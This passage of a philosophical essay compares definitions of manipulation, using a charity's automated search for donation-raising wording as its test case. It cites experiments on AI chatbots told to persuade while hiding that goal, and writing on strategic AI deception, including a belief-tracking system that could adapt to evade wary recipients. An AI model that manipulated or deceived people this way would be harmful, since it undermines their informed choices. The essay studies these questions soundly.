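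| Bělohrad and Whitfield | The influencer's intentions | Open | Open |

To apply Strudler's test, the charity needs four groups of new recipients, because a label might change how people respond to any request. Two groups get the old request, two get the charity message, and one group of each pair also sees the label. Suppose 5% of recipients donate after the old request, with or without the label. If 9% donate after the labeled charity message, the effect didn't depend on readers' ignorance of the search. If only 5% do, the wording worked because readers didn't know about the search, and by Strudler's condition the original message was manipulation. The charity could reach that conclusion without anyone knowing why the wording worked. With 10,000 people in each group, it could measure the change in the effect to within about one percentage point.

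If the message still works with the label, it may still be manipulative, because Strudler's condition is sufficient for manipulation but not necessary. The label also reveals only part of the chain of events. A magician can announce that he is about to fool the audience and still do it, though the trick would fail if they knew how he did it. Similarly, the charity's message might still work after any announcement about testing but stop working once readers learned that it was, say, making them feel guilty over nothing.

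Experiments on AI persuasion suggest that the effect of a label depends on what it discloses. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

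Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested something closer to the charity's label. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. On a 100-point scale, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, by 13.1 points with a label saying that AI was involved, and by 6.3 points when the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions. So about half the effect depended on people not knowing those instructions. This result is hard to classify under Strudler's condition because of the word "only", although the condition may hold for some participants and not for others.

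The charity's label might well have a smaller effect than the chatbot's, because the charity has no instruction to conceal its goal. The chatbot's label revealed such an instruction, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effect of revealing it from the effect of revealing the aim and the method.

People who saw the chatbot's instructions also rated the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. The hidden-influence view could explain this, even though seeing the instructions made the influence less hidden. People can't object to influence they haven't noticed, so the other participants may have given lower ratings only because the influence was well hidden from them.

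A label can also become a means of influence. If candor wins readers' trust and the label raises donations, a search that tried it would keep it for that reason. Klenk argues that disclosure can itself be manipulative when the people disclosing something don't care whether it reveals reasons, which follows from Klenk's own account of manipulation. (Whether a label would make donors' consent valid is a further question.)

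### Manipulation in plain sight

The standard objection to all these views is that a lot of manipulation is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that when a teenager nags for a new phone, the parent knows exactly what the teenager wants. Whitfield's appeal to deniability doesn't obviously help, because nagging works even if the teenager can't plausibly deny wanting the phone. Cohen imagines a mother who disapproves of a trivial decision in her daughter's private life and asks how her daughter can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter recognizes the tactic, but it still works on her.

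Klenk gives the example of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who hadn't planned to have children. As she approaches 30, she starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She understands why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts. She is like someone who reads the labeled charity message and gives anyway, except that she has a much better idea of what is influencing her.

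Defenders of hiddenness can deny that such cases are manipulation. Carroll and colleagues, who think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, argue that a person who knows about an influence and assents to it is being persuaded, and that one who knows and doesn't assent is being coerced. Bělohrad also classifies open cases as coercion. Cohen replies that drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives to charm doctors into prescribing their drugs. The doctors know why the representatives are there and the tactic still works, but it would be absurd to say the companies coerced them. Calling it persuasion is no better, at least if persuasion means giving someone a good reason to prescribe a drug.

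Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride isn't manipulating her if she notices, even though he does the same thing either way. Similarly, if one of two recipients of the charity message had read about the search, the charity might have manipulated only the other. Klenk thinks this wrongly makes manipulation depend on the victim's reaction. Requiring manipulation to be hidden suggests that victims have a duty to be more alert, and it encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

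I find this objection less damaging than the examples of open manipulation. Deception also depends on the victim, since a liar deceives nobody who sees through the lie, and we don't blame the people he fools. Defenders could say that manipulation only requires an attempt at hidden influence, even if the attempt fails. But Klenk notes that Susser and colleagues reject this weaker definition. It would also imply that the charity isn't manipulating anyone, because its staff aren't trying to hide the mechanism.

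Klenk also thinks hiddenness isn't sufficient for manipulation. A patient may not notice what a nurse does during an operation, but the nurse isn't manipulating him. Defenders of the hiddenness requirement can accept this, because they generally claim only that hiddenness is necessary. But then we can't conclude that the charity is manipulating its donors just because the mechanism is hidden.

### Measuring how hidden an influence is

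Even people who reject these definitions may want to know how hidden an influence is, because hidden influence is harder to resist. The simplest method is to ask people whether they noticed it, but Carroll and colleagues warn that asking may prompt them to say yes. Memory is also unreliable. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of the people who had seen no label later remembered seeing one.

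Researchers can do better by comparing people's beliefs about an influence with the facts. In a study listed by Bengio and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of biased AI suggestions. Their beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% detected the bias. Researchers can judge whether people detected a bias only if they know what it is. They could check what the charity's readers believe about its aim, its search and the size of the effect, but not what they believe about the mechanism, which nobody understands.

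Carroll and colleagues also doubt that the same kinds of ignorance should count in every context. Some of the research they cite measures understanding by whether people can predict what a model will do. The charity's program always picks the message with the highest score, so anyone could pass that test without knowing how the message affects its readers.

The four-group experiment partly avoids this problem because it measures how much an effect depends on ignorance, not how much people know. The charity could also use it to test guesses about the mechanism, by warning some readers that the wording might make them feel guilty and warning others about an irrelevant feature such as the font. If only the guilt warning removed the extra donations, and neither warning changed the response to the old request, the charity would have some evidence that the message worked through guilt that readers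 hadn't noticed.

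## Views that look at what the influence does to a person's reasoning

If the charity message works by making people feel guilty over nothing, the guilt is a problem both because they don't notice it and because it makes them decide badly. Many philosophers define manipulation by this second kind of problem, the damage to reasoning. Applying some of their definitions requires knowing how the influence works, which nobody does in this case. Other definitions depend mainly on what people end up believing, feeling or choosing, and the charity could learn a lot about that by asking them.

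### Going around reason

On one common view, manipulation bypasses reason, changing a person's choice without engaging their capacity to deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, where a message that viewers never notice makes them buy a drink. (Real subliminal messages are probably far less powerful.) Eric Cave defines "motive manipulation" as influence that engages a person's unconscious motives instead of the things she consciously cares about, though he doesn't claim that all manipulation is like this. Allen Wood describes manipulation more broadly, as influence that circumvents people's rational decision-making. Researchers who test AI systems have adopted similar language. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing decisions by "deliberately circumventing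 or depreciating" people's capacity to reason.

Influence rarely bypasses a person's reasoning completely. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) takes an example of complete bypassing from Harry Frankfurt, in which a man uses advanced technology to control another man's choices by acting directly on his brain. But most manipulators need their targets to think. Gorin imagines a presidential candidate, a religious skeptic, who quotes Scripture so that religious voters will conclude that he is like them. The tactic works only on people who can draw that conclusion. The charity message probably doesn't bypass reasoning completely either, since donors have to read it and decide how much to give.

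Defenders of the view can say instead that manipulation either bypasses people's rational capacities or subverts them. Politicians subvert the public's reasoning when they frighten people into accepting a bill that gives politicians more power, because they create a state of mind in which people judge badly. A manipulator can also exploit an existing weakness. In Gorin's example, a 90-year-old patient insists on a treatment that her doctor thinks would be wasted on her. He tells her the death rate instead of the survival rate, and the framing effect leads her to decide against the treatment. The charity message could work in either of these ways, or in neither.

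### When nobody can tell

The charity message may already be manipulation under these accounts, unless they also require intent. If it works by engaging donors' unconscious wish to please their parents, then it has manipulated them in Cave's sense since the first email went out, even if psychologists only discover this ten years later.

The answer changes if the influencer must bypass or subvert reason intentionally, which Gorin takes to be the dominant view. The charity's staff have no such intention, so we can conclude, without knowing how the message works, that it isn't manipulation. Without the intent requirement, we don't know whether it is. Readers can easily mistake the second answer for the first. If the staff truthfully announced that they had no evidence that their message bypasses anyone's reason, readers might be reassured, even though the staff also have very little evidence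 that it doesn't.

Wood argues that words like "manipulation" should refer to objective facts about a situation, so that people can debate whether those facts make it wrong. That seems sensible, but here the relevant fact is what happens in donors' minds, and nobody knows what that is. It may also differ between donors, since the message could move some by making the need clearer and others by making them feel guilty.

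The charity can still gather evidence without a full explanation. For example, it could send both requests to new people and ask everyone who tries to donate to confirm the gift a day later. If 5% still give after the old request but the rate for the other request falls from 9% to 5%, the extra donations would seem to depend on people not stopping to think. If the rate stayed at 9%, bypassing would look less likely, though it would remain possible, because an unconscious motive can last more than a day and people like to stick to what they have said they will do.

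### Causing a mistake

Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically or probably against their self-interest. This resembles Noggle's 1996 definition, but Barnhill doesn't require the influencer to be attempting anything.

Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) defends the Mistake Account, on which manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he means two kinds of mistake. Trickery gives people a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while pressure makes them act akratically, or against their own better judgment. The account can therefore count a teenager's nagging as manipulative when a parent buys a phone to stop it, knowing that this is a bad idea. But a parent might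 also reasonably decide that some peace is worth the price of a phone, and it isn't obvious that the nagging would then stop being manipulative.

The charity can look for mistakes without knowing how its message produces them. It could ask random readers of each request what they believe about the shelter. Suppose 12% of those who read the charity message think the shelter will close this week without their help, compared with 4% of those who read the old request. The shelter is in no danger, so the message has caused false beliefs even though every sentence in it is true.

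Noggle's account also requires the influence to work through the mistake, and the mistake might be only a side effect. The charity could test this in the same way as with the guilt warning, by adding a line to both requests saying that the shelter isn't about to close. If the extra donations disappeared and the rest remained, the false belief probably caused the extra ones, and the charity would have learned much of why the message works. So showing that an influence is manipulation on this account usually requires explaining at least part of how it works. Finding no mistake would prove less, because the staff can test only for mistakes they have thought of. Mistaken emotions are even harder to test for, because a survey can measure how guilty readers feel but not how guilty they ought to feel.

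Other accounts refer to reasons. In a later paper (2018), Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. Their targets may fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Detecting the second possibility requires some knowledge of how the influence works. A donor may have an excellent reason to give but do so only because the wording flattered her, which nobody could tell from the gift alone.

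| | What one has to find out | Does the definition mention intent? | The charity message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | Whether it engages unconscious motives | No | Unknown |
| The dominant view, according to Gorin | Whether it bypasses or subverts reason | Yes | Not manipulation |
| Barnhill | Whether it makes beliefs, desires or emotions worse | No | Unknown, but partly testable |
| Noggle (2025) | Whether it works by causing a mistake | No | Unknown, but partly testable |
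| Gorin (2018) | Whether it tracks reasons | Yes | Depends on what "deliberately" means |
| Renzo | Whether it makes people respond badly to their reasons | Yes | Not manipulation |

Gorin's entry is uncertain because the staff deliberately ran a search that ignored reasons, but they weren't trying to find a message that tracked reasons poorly.

### Innocent feelings and manipulative arguments

A lot of influence that isn't rational seems harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic warnings about texting while driving, which may give drivers no new information, and appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine having done to them what they are about to do to others. A charity that asks readers to imagine sleeping outside in January does much the same. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* similarly doubts that influence is wrong merely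 because it doesn't encourage people to reflect.

Defenders of the bypassing view can reply that emotions are often a rational response to a situation, so appealing to them need not bypass reason. But then they have to say which appeals to emotion are rational, which is nearly the question their definition was supposed to answer. If psychologists discovered that the charity message works by making readers sad, we would still have to ask whether the sadness was appropriate before we could tell whether the message was manipulation.

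Gorin raises the opposite problem, that people can manipulate with good arguments. In one of his examples, Candidate Green runs for president only to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she admitted this, so she hires pollsters, adopts whatever other policies are most popular and argues for them persuasively. Gorin stipulates that these policies are the right ones. People therefore vote for her for good reasons, although most of them oppose the environmental policies she pursues once in office. In another example, someone gives a friend sound advice for two months so that the friend will later believe a lie, but has to leave the country before telling it. In both cases people reason well but still seem to be manipulated.

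Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* describes a related tactic, in which a speaker argues for something he believes and can justify, but deliberately leaves out a true fact because he fears it would mislead his listener. For example, a fundraiser might leave out a figure for administrative costs that looks worse than it is.

If Gorin is right, the charity message could still be manipulative even if we discovered that it works by giving readers a good reason. But Green's case depends heavily on her secret. If she openly offered to support whatever voters liked in exchange for a free hand on emissions, that would be a bargain, and it would be hard to call it manipulation. Her example shows that a hidden purpose can make good arguments manipulative. It is much weaker evidence that choosing good arguments for their effectiveness makes them manipulative when the purpose is open,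 as it is with the charity.

Philosophers also disagree about which reasons count. Gorin imagines a man who believes that life would not be worth living without God. His cousin, who stands to inherit his money, wants him to kill himself and so uses powerful arguments to persuade him that there is no God. The man then kills himself. His reasoning was sound given what he believed, but he had no good reason to die. So whether the cousin damaged his reasoning depends on whether we judge it by his own beliefs and values or by what he really had reason to do.

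Suppose one reader of the charity message is behind on her rent but believes she must help anyone who asks. Her gift makes sense by her own values but not by her interests alone, and a moral theory might support either conclusion. The encyclopedia's entry concludes that definitions based on tracking reasons are hard to evaluate until their authors say which reasons they mean.

### What people would endorse on reflection

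In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) avoids some of these problems by letting people judge their own choices. He defines a statement as manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the person's behavior "further away from the behavior that she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions".

A person is in semi-ideal conditions if someone has presented her with all the relevant information available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet, and she has had enough time to think, given how difficult the choice is. Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions. He keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could approximate them and see what people say.

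To endorse a choice is to regard it as "rational or otherwise appropriate in her actual circumstances". Tarsney doesn't ask what the better-informed person would do herself, because her situation is different. For example, someone who knows little about a charity may be right to look it up before giving, but someone who already has all the information doesn't need to. The definition also needs a baseline, which in the simplest case is what the person would have chosen without the statement. The statement is then manipulative if it tends to make her switch to an option that she would, on reflection, consider worse.

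None of this refers to what the speaker intended or how the statement worked. Tarsney leaves out intentions partly because philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have any, but mainly because he is concerned with the effects on people. He points out that a political campaign could send voters misleading texts written by a language model without any of its staff knowing or intending it. He leaves out how the statement worked because bypassing deliberation can be harmless. If an AI system were so reliable that people took its advice without thinking, they might still make choices they would endorse.

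He also refuses to judge people's choices by what is objectively good. That standard would allow an AI system to exaggerate the psychological benefits of giving to charity to offset people's selfishness. So the charity can't defend its message by saying that people ought to give more.

### Four hundred extra donors

For every 10,000 people who receive it, the charity message produces 400 more donors than the old request. Some of these additional donors would probably endorse their gifts, such as a reader who had been meaning to give for months. Others might not, such as a reader who is behind on her rent or one who would rather have given to a different charity. Under Tarsney's definition, it doesn't matter whether guilt or clear writing moved them.

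Tarsney suggests measuring such effects by comparing what people choose without a statement, what they choose after seeing it, and what they endorse in conditions as close to semi-ideal as researchers can manage. Comparing totals isn't enough. Suppose 3,000 of every 10,000 people would endorse giving, and the message raises the number of donors from 500 to 900, which is closer to 3,000. All 400 extra donors could still be among the 7,000 who would not endorse it, so the charity has to ask the donors themselves.

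It can't pick out the extra donors, but it can subtract one group from the other. It would give every donor in both groups the charity's accounts, independent assessments of its work and information about other uses of the money. After a week, it would ask them whether giving had been better than not giving, in the circumstances they were in at the time. The results might look like this:

| Per 10,000 recipients | Old request | Charity message | Difference |
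|---|---|---|---|
| Donors who endorse their gift | 440 | 740 | 300 |
| Donors who do not | 60 | 160 | 100 |
| All donors | 500 | 900 | 400 |

If everyone answered, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 235 to 365 for the extra endorsed gifts and from about 71 to 129 for the others. To read the differences as describing the 400 extra donors, we have to assume that the message didn't put off anyone who would have given in response to the old request, and that people who would have given either way judge their gifts the same whichever request they saw. The more serious problem is that people tend to defend what they have already done, so the true number who would reject their gifts may be higher.

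Whether this result makes the message manipulative depends on what "tends to" means. The message moves three people toward a choice they would endorse for every one it moves away from such a choice, so it isn't manipulative toward recipients as a whole. But 100 people made a choice that they would reject and that they would not have made after the old request. Even after the study, nobody could identify these 100 people, because the charity would know only which 160 donors reject their gifts, and about 60 of those would have given anyway.

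It seems best to apply the definition separately to each group the charity can recognize, because an average can hide people whom the message regularly misleads. If most of the 100 were behind on their rent, the message would be manipulative toward people in that position, and the charity could stop sending it to them. If nothing distinguished the 100 from the other 300, the charity would risk misleading anyone the message moves. The evaluation question would then include whether the 300 endorsed gifts justify the other 100, and an easy refund would strengthen the charity's case.

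The old request has the same problem. Comparing the two requests shows only what the new wording added, but Tarsney compares a person's choice with what she would have done if the speaker hadn't intervened at all. Perhaps nobody would have given that day without an email. In that case, the old request led 12% of its donors, 60 people, to make gifts they reject, compared with 25% of the extra donors the new wording brought in. Almost any appeal that goes to enough people will lead some of them to a choice they wouldn't endorse.

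### Who decides what better conditions are

The donors' answers will depend on which facts somebody judges relevant and on the order, wording and layout in which they are presented. The charity already knows that a change of wording can nearly double donations. If it tested 1,000 versions of the information pack, it might well find one that made far more donors endorse their gifts, for reasons nobody understood. It would then be relying on the pack's unexplained influence to approve the unexplained influence of the original appeal.

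Tarsney avoids requiring that people in semi-ideal conditions reason well, because that would take a controversial judgment about what good reasoning is. Cave, Barnhill and the others face much the same difficulty. A practical answer is to have groups with opposing interests, such as the charity, a rival charity and a consumer group, each write a pack. The choice of pack wouldn't matter much if the number of extra donors who reject their gifts stayed near 100 whichever pack they read, but the study would have settled very little if that number ranged from 50 to 250.

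Limiting the information to what is publicly available causes another problem. Candidate Green has told nobody about her plan, so voters in semi-ideal conditions wouldn't know about it and might well endorse their votes. The same is true of a fraud that nobody has exposed. Adding whatever the speaker knows could fix this. Donors would then learn about the charity's search and its results, but they still wouldn't learn why the wording works, since the charity doesn't know either.

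Someone who later learned that a charity's message had worked through guilt might still think she was right to give, while resenting how the charity got her to do it. On Tarsney's definition, the message didn't manipulate her, because she endorses the choice. Renzo could say that she did the right thing for the wrong reason, and he would count that as manipulation if the charity had intended it. Her resentment suggests that people care about more than the choice they end up with.

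### Honest mistakes

Thormann (2026) argues in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that definitions based only on behavior can't separate deception from error. In his example, Mary thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. She shows the phone to John, who then believes it too. Tarsney defines a statement as deceptive if it leads someone to a belief they would not endorse if they had all the information, and he defines manipulative statements the same way, with choices in place of beliefs. John would not endorse his belief if he knew the real date, so the definition implies that Mary's statement was deceptive, although she was only mistaken.

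Thormann says the same thing happens with AI. Suppose a language model has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, although none exists. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to one of the forums as evidence. The output matches the model's internal record of what is true, but it still counts as deceptive under the definition.

Thormann writes about deception, but the objection also applies to manipulation. If a friend misremembers a timetable and sends you to the station an hour early, you make a choice that you wouldn't endorse with full information. Nobody would say that your friend manipulated you, any more than a streak of mud manipulates someone who mistakes it for a crack.

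Tarsney can accept much of this. He wants stricter standards for AI than for people, and he is willing to broaden "deceptive" and "manipulative" to cover behavior that we wouldn't describe that way in a human. Thormann also acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not the strategic deception that Thormann has in mind. The objection therefore does more damage to an account of what manipulation is than to an account of which influences lead people astray. A charity whose message produced 100 gifts that donors reject would be open to criticism even if we didn't call the message manipulative.

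Thormann's own definition requires the deceiver to have states that work like beliefs and desires, though they can be much simpler than ours. He thinks even a thermostat has them, because it responds to both the measured temperature and the target, and each can change independently. The charity's program might have such states too, but strategic deception also requires states that track what other people believe, and the program has none.

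He argues that this difference matters for safety, because a system that tracks people's beliefs can adapt to each person and is more likely to deceive them. Suppose a second charity uses such a system and also gets 300 extra gifts that donors endorse and 100 that they reject. Tarsney's test gives the two charities the same result. That seems right for judging what has already happened to their donors, but if donors grew wary, the second system could infer what they had come to suspect and avoid it in its messages.

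## Views that look at why the influence was chosen

Nobody knows what the charity message does in its readers' minds, but the charity knows that it chose this wording over the other 999 because it brought in the most donations. Two accounts of manipulation start from this kind of fact about why an influence was chosen. Both were developed with recommender systems in mind, which also influence people in ways that nobody planned.

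### Mud, strangers and algorithms

*Manipulative Machines* (Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, 2022) uses two cases to show the problem with simply dropping intention as a requirement for manipulation. In one, Jane mistakes a streak of mud for a crack. In the other, a stranger makes Daniel want to drink by resembling his ex-partner. It would be absurd to say that the mud manipulated Jane or that the stranger manipulated Daniel. Yet mud can make a person's beliefs worse, which is the kind of effect Barnhill's account describes, and a stranger's face can circumvent rational decision-making, which is the kind Wood's describes.

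Restoring the requirement would exclude the mud and the stranger, but it would also exclude the Instagram recommender, whose engineer didn't foresee that it would promote insurrection videos. In their summary of the paper for Cardiff University, Pepp and colleagues instead say that a feature counts as manipulation only if its tendency to influence people in this way is part of why it is there (the selection condition). This excludes the mud, which isn't there because it looks like a crack, and the stranger, whose looks aren't explained by Daniel's reaction. It doesn't exclude the recommender, which shows people those videos partly because the videos keep them watching for longer than they would rationally have chosen to.

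A change to Daniel's story shows what the condition adds. Suppose he starts drinking again, and a restaurant uses a program that assigns waiters to customers based on past sales. Daniel orders more wine whenever a particular waiter serves him, so the program keeps sending that waiter. Nobody at the restaurant knows that the waiter looks like his ex-partner. But the resemblance now helps explain why the waiter is at his table, and it is much less strange to say that something is manipulating him.

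The selection condition is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient. For example, restaurants keep dishes on the menu because people order them, and this is not manipulative. Pepp and colleagues therefore combine the condition with an account of bad influence as influence that bypasses rational decision-making, but one could use Barnhill's or Noggle's account instead.

### What the charity's search selected

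The charity message meets the selection condition, whatever its mechanism turns out to be. Sailors drank lemon juice because it prevented scurvy, and the vitamin C in it prevented scurvy, so they drank it partly because of the vitamin C, before anyone had heard of vitamins. Similarly, if the message raises donations by making people feel unduly guilty, the charity uses it partly because it has that effect, although nobody knows this.

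Side effects don't make a message manipulative on this account. The winning message may happen to be the shortest, and it may leave some readers thinking that the shelter is about to close. If neither fact affects donations, the charity isn't using the message because of them. The false belief would still be a good reason to rewrite the message.

The selection condition also fails if the winning version was chosen by luck. If all 1,000 versions were equally good, the charity would be using the winner, which scored about 7%, because of a lucky sample and not because of any tendency to move people. But a version with a true rate of 9% would almost certainly beat 999 versions with a true rate of 5%, and the charity would then be using it because of its tendency to move people.

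Businesses already choose designs in this way. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* describes an example from Harry Brignull, a writer on deceptive web design. Software can test versions of a web page and install the winner automatically, so a designer who only wanted a good page may end up with one that exploits its visitors. The designer would not count as a manipulator on Noggle's 1996 account. The page itself is manipulative on Pepp and colleagues' account if it works by bypassing visitors' reasoning. We can't yet say whether the charity message is manipulative on their account, because we don't know whether its influence is bad.

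### Whether to change the concept

Pepp and colleagues consider three ways to understand people who call an algorithm manipulative. They may be using the ordinary concept correctly, in which case philosophers who require intention have misdescribed it. They may be talking loosely, as we do when we say a car refuses to start. Or the ordinary concept may require intention but now serve us badly, in which case we should adopt a better one.

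Ordinary usage doesn't clearly settle the matter. Manne's example of Joan and her presents suggests that people don't insist on a conscious plan, but Joan, unlike an algorithm, has a mind. An improved concept of manipulation is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on how people already speak. Pepp and colleagues argue that it would direct attention to whether a company took enough care before releasing an algorithm, and away from what a particular engineer intended. Its drawback is that many people will hear "manipulation" as an accusation of bad intent even when the speaker doesn't mean it that way.

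### Crickets and cuckoos

Biologists have long used a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intention. In *Animal Signals* (1978), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed that a signal evolves because it gets another animal to do something that benefits the signaler. They argued against the assumption that animals signal to share information for their mutual benefit. For example, when a male cricket sings, a female walks to his burrow on her own. No cricket planned this, but crickets sing as they do because those that sang this way left more offspring, so the song meets the selection condition.

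The precedent shows that an influence can have a purpose, in a respectable scientific sense, without anyone having intended it. It doesn't show that such influence is manipulation in the sense that worries donors. Dawkins and Krebs's term covers the female cricket even though she usually gains from finding a mate. Her case, like that of the popular soup, is a reason to think that selection alone can't make an influence bad.

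The main reply to Dawkins and Krebs was that receivers evolve too. If responding to a signal usually harmed responders, natural selection would favor animals that ignored it, so a signal that lasts should benefit its receivers on average. Krebs and Dawkins took this into account in 1984 by describing an arms race in which receivers evolve to predict what signalers will do. John Maynard Smith and David Harper later added to the definition of a signal that it must work because the receiver's response has also evolved.

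Donors have some of the same protection, since they can learn to ignore appeals they regret answering. The Obama campaign's emails, for example, became less effective over time. But reed warblers keep feeding cuckoo chicks much bigger than themselves, because responding to a begging chick usually helps their own young. Donors likewise rely on habits that serve them well with most appeals, and within days a search can find wording that exploits those habits, before donors have had time to learn to ignore it.

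Some AI researchers have borrowed directly from this literature. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, define deception without mentioning intention. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to an action that benefits or could benefit the signaler, the action makes sense given what the receiver believes, and this belief doesn't match the signaler's own. But a slip of the tongue can meet all three conditions. Suppose a shop assistant means to say that a coat is partly wool but says that it is wool, and the customer believes her and buys it. The shop gains, the purchase makes sense given the customer's belief, and the assistant believes something else.

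Chen and colleagues also say that deceptive signals systematically cause false beliefs, and the selection condition is one way to make "systematically" precise. It excludes the slip, because the slip's effect on customers isn't why it happened. It would include the same words if assistants who used them earned more commission and new staff copied the most successful assistants, even if nobody noticed that the words were false.

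### From careless to indifferent influence

Klenk defines manipulation entirely by how someone or something came to choose the influence, so this view doesn't need a separate account of bad influence. In the 2021 version, a person acts manipulatively if she aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons there may be for doing so. Klenk called this careless influence.

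The meditation app Headspace, which sends users reminders to be mindful, illustrates the idea. We can ask whether its designers would have chosen these reminders even if the reminders hadn't revealed any reason to be mindful. If they would have, because what they wanted was for people to use the app more, then the reminders are manipulative. (Klenk's text has "no" as the incriminating answer, but the definition requires "yes".)

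Klenk explains in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that a method reveals reasons if it helps a person act on reasons because she recognizes them. An argument can do this, but so can a picture or a display of emotion. Whether a method reveals reasons also depends on the audience. Klenk (2024) gives an example in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, where telling someone that an algorithm determines her credit rating reveals nothing if she has never heard of credit ratings.

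The name of the view has changed. Klenk called the influence "negligent" in *Interpersonal Manipulation* and later "indifferent". *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) explains that the word "careless" had suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan with great care. Iago, for example, takes enormous trouble over Othello but is indifferent to whether his actions help Othello see what Othello has reason to believe.

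More importantly, the later version applies more easily to machines. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk suggests that an influence can be purposeful because it has a function, even if nobody intended it. The function of YouTube's recommender is to keep people watching, and this explains what it shows them. Klenk defines manipulation as purposeful influence whose means are not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the target.

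In 2021, Klenk suggested that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most machines couldn't comprehend causality, let alone reasons. But if having the right function is enough to make influence non-manipulative, a machine could avoid manipulating people without comprehending anything. A program that only sorts a table could have the function of informing people if the numbers in the table measured how well informed they were.

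On this definition, the charity message is manipulation. The search's function is to raise donations, and it picked the message for its giving rate, not because the message reveals reasons. We can tell this by reading the program, without knowing anything about the donors' minds. The message that won by luck with a 7% score would also count, because the charity chose it in the same way, even though its wording has no special effect on anyone.

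### Two searches, one message

Suppose another shelter charity, Hearth, starts from the same 1,000 versions with its own name at the bottom. It gives readers of each version a short quiz about what the charity does. Its program ranks the versions by average quiz score, without using any donation data. By coincidence the same wording wins, and again 9% of readers give.

Klenk's view implies that the original charity manipulates its readers and that Hearth doesn't, although they send the same words and the same share of people give. On the account of Pepp and colleagues, the answer also depends on how the wording works. If we count undue guilt as bad influence, the two views compare as follows:

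| How the wording raises giving | What the search scored | Pepp and colleagues | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| By making the need easier to grasp | Donations | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| By making the need easier to grasp | Understanding | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Through undue guilt | Donations | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Through undue guilt | Understanding | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

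On both views, Hearth does not manipulate its readers even if they donate out of undue guilt, as long as the guilt didn't improve their quiz scores. The guilt would then be a side effect of wording that Hearth chose because it informs people.

There are good reasons to judge identical words differently depending on why they were chosen. A doctor who recommends a drug because it suits the patient may use the same sentence as one who recommends it because the manufacturer pays her. Patients would care about the difference even if the drug was the right one. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, makes a similar point about Othello. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still complain about how he came to hold it.

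The scoring rule also helps predict what each charity will send next. When the wording loses its effect, the original charity's search will pick whatever raises donations then, which may well be something that frightens people. Hearth's search would pick a frightening message only if it also taught readers more.

But a woman might receive both emails on the same morning and happen to open the original charity's. If she had opened Hearth's, she would have read the same sentences, had the same thoughts and given the same amount. It is hard to believe that only one of the emails would have manipulated her. Klenk objects to the hidden-influence view because it makes manipulation depend on the victim's reaction. The indifference view has the opposite fault, because it makes manipulation depend on a scoring rule that may make no difference to the victim.

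Klenk can answer that the definition concerns manipulative action and leaves open what it takes to be manipulated. The 2022 chapter gives a separate account of that, on which a person's behavior is manipulated if an injustice explains it. The original charity could then act manipulatively without its donors being manipulated, for example if they gave because the wording informed them well. This distinction seems right. Hearth's way of choosing is a good reason to trust it more, but it doesn't give the original charity's donors much reason to regret their gifts.

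The case also raises a problem for a test in Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation*. The test compares the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they had aimed to reveal reasons. The wording that Hearth's search identifies as best for informing people is the one the original charity already uses. The charity therefore passes the test, even though it is manipulative under the definition.

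### Tested advertisements and health leaflets

A health agency tests 20 truthful leaflets about a vaccine and prints the one that gets the most people to book an appointment. On the indifference view, this is manipulation, and so is nearly every advertisement that a company has tested for its effect on sales. Klenk accepts that very many economic interactions count as manipulative, but replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition. Parents often get small children to do things without explaining why, and this is usually not wrong. Klenk also notes that someone may explain an algorithm to the public for the wrong reasons and still inform people well.

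This reply is consistent, but it makes the word "manipulation" much less informative. A donor who hears that a charity manipulated her wants to know whether she has a complaint, and on Klenk's view she couldn't tell from that alone. Klenk suggests in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulation is wrong where the norms of a situation call for persuasion. People who disagree about tested leaflets would then still disagree, but about those norms.

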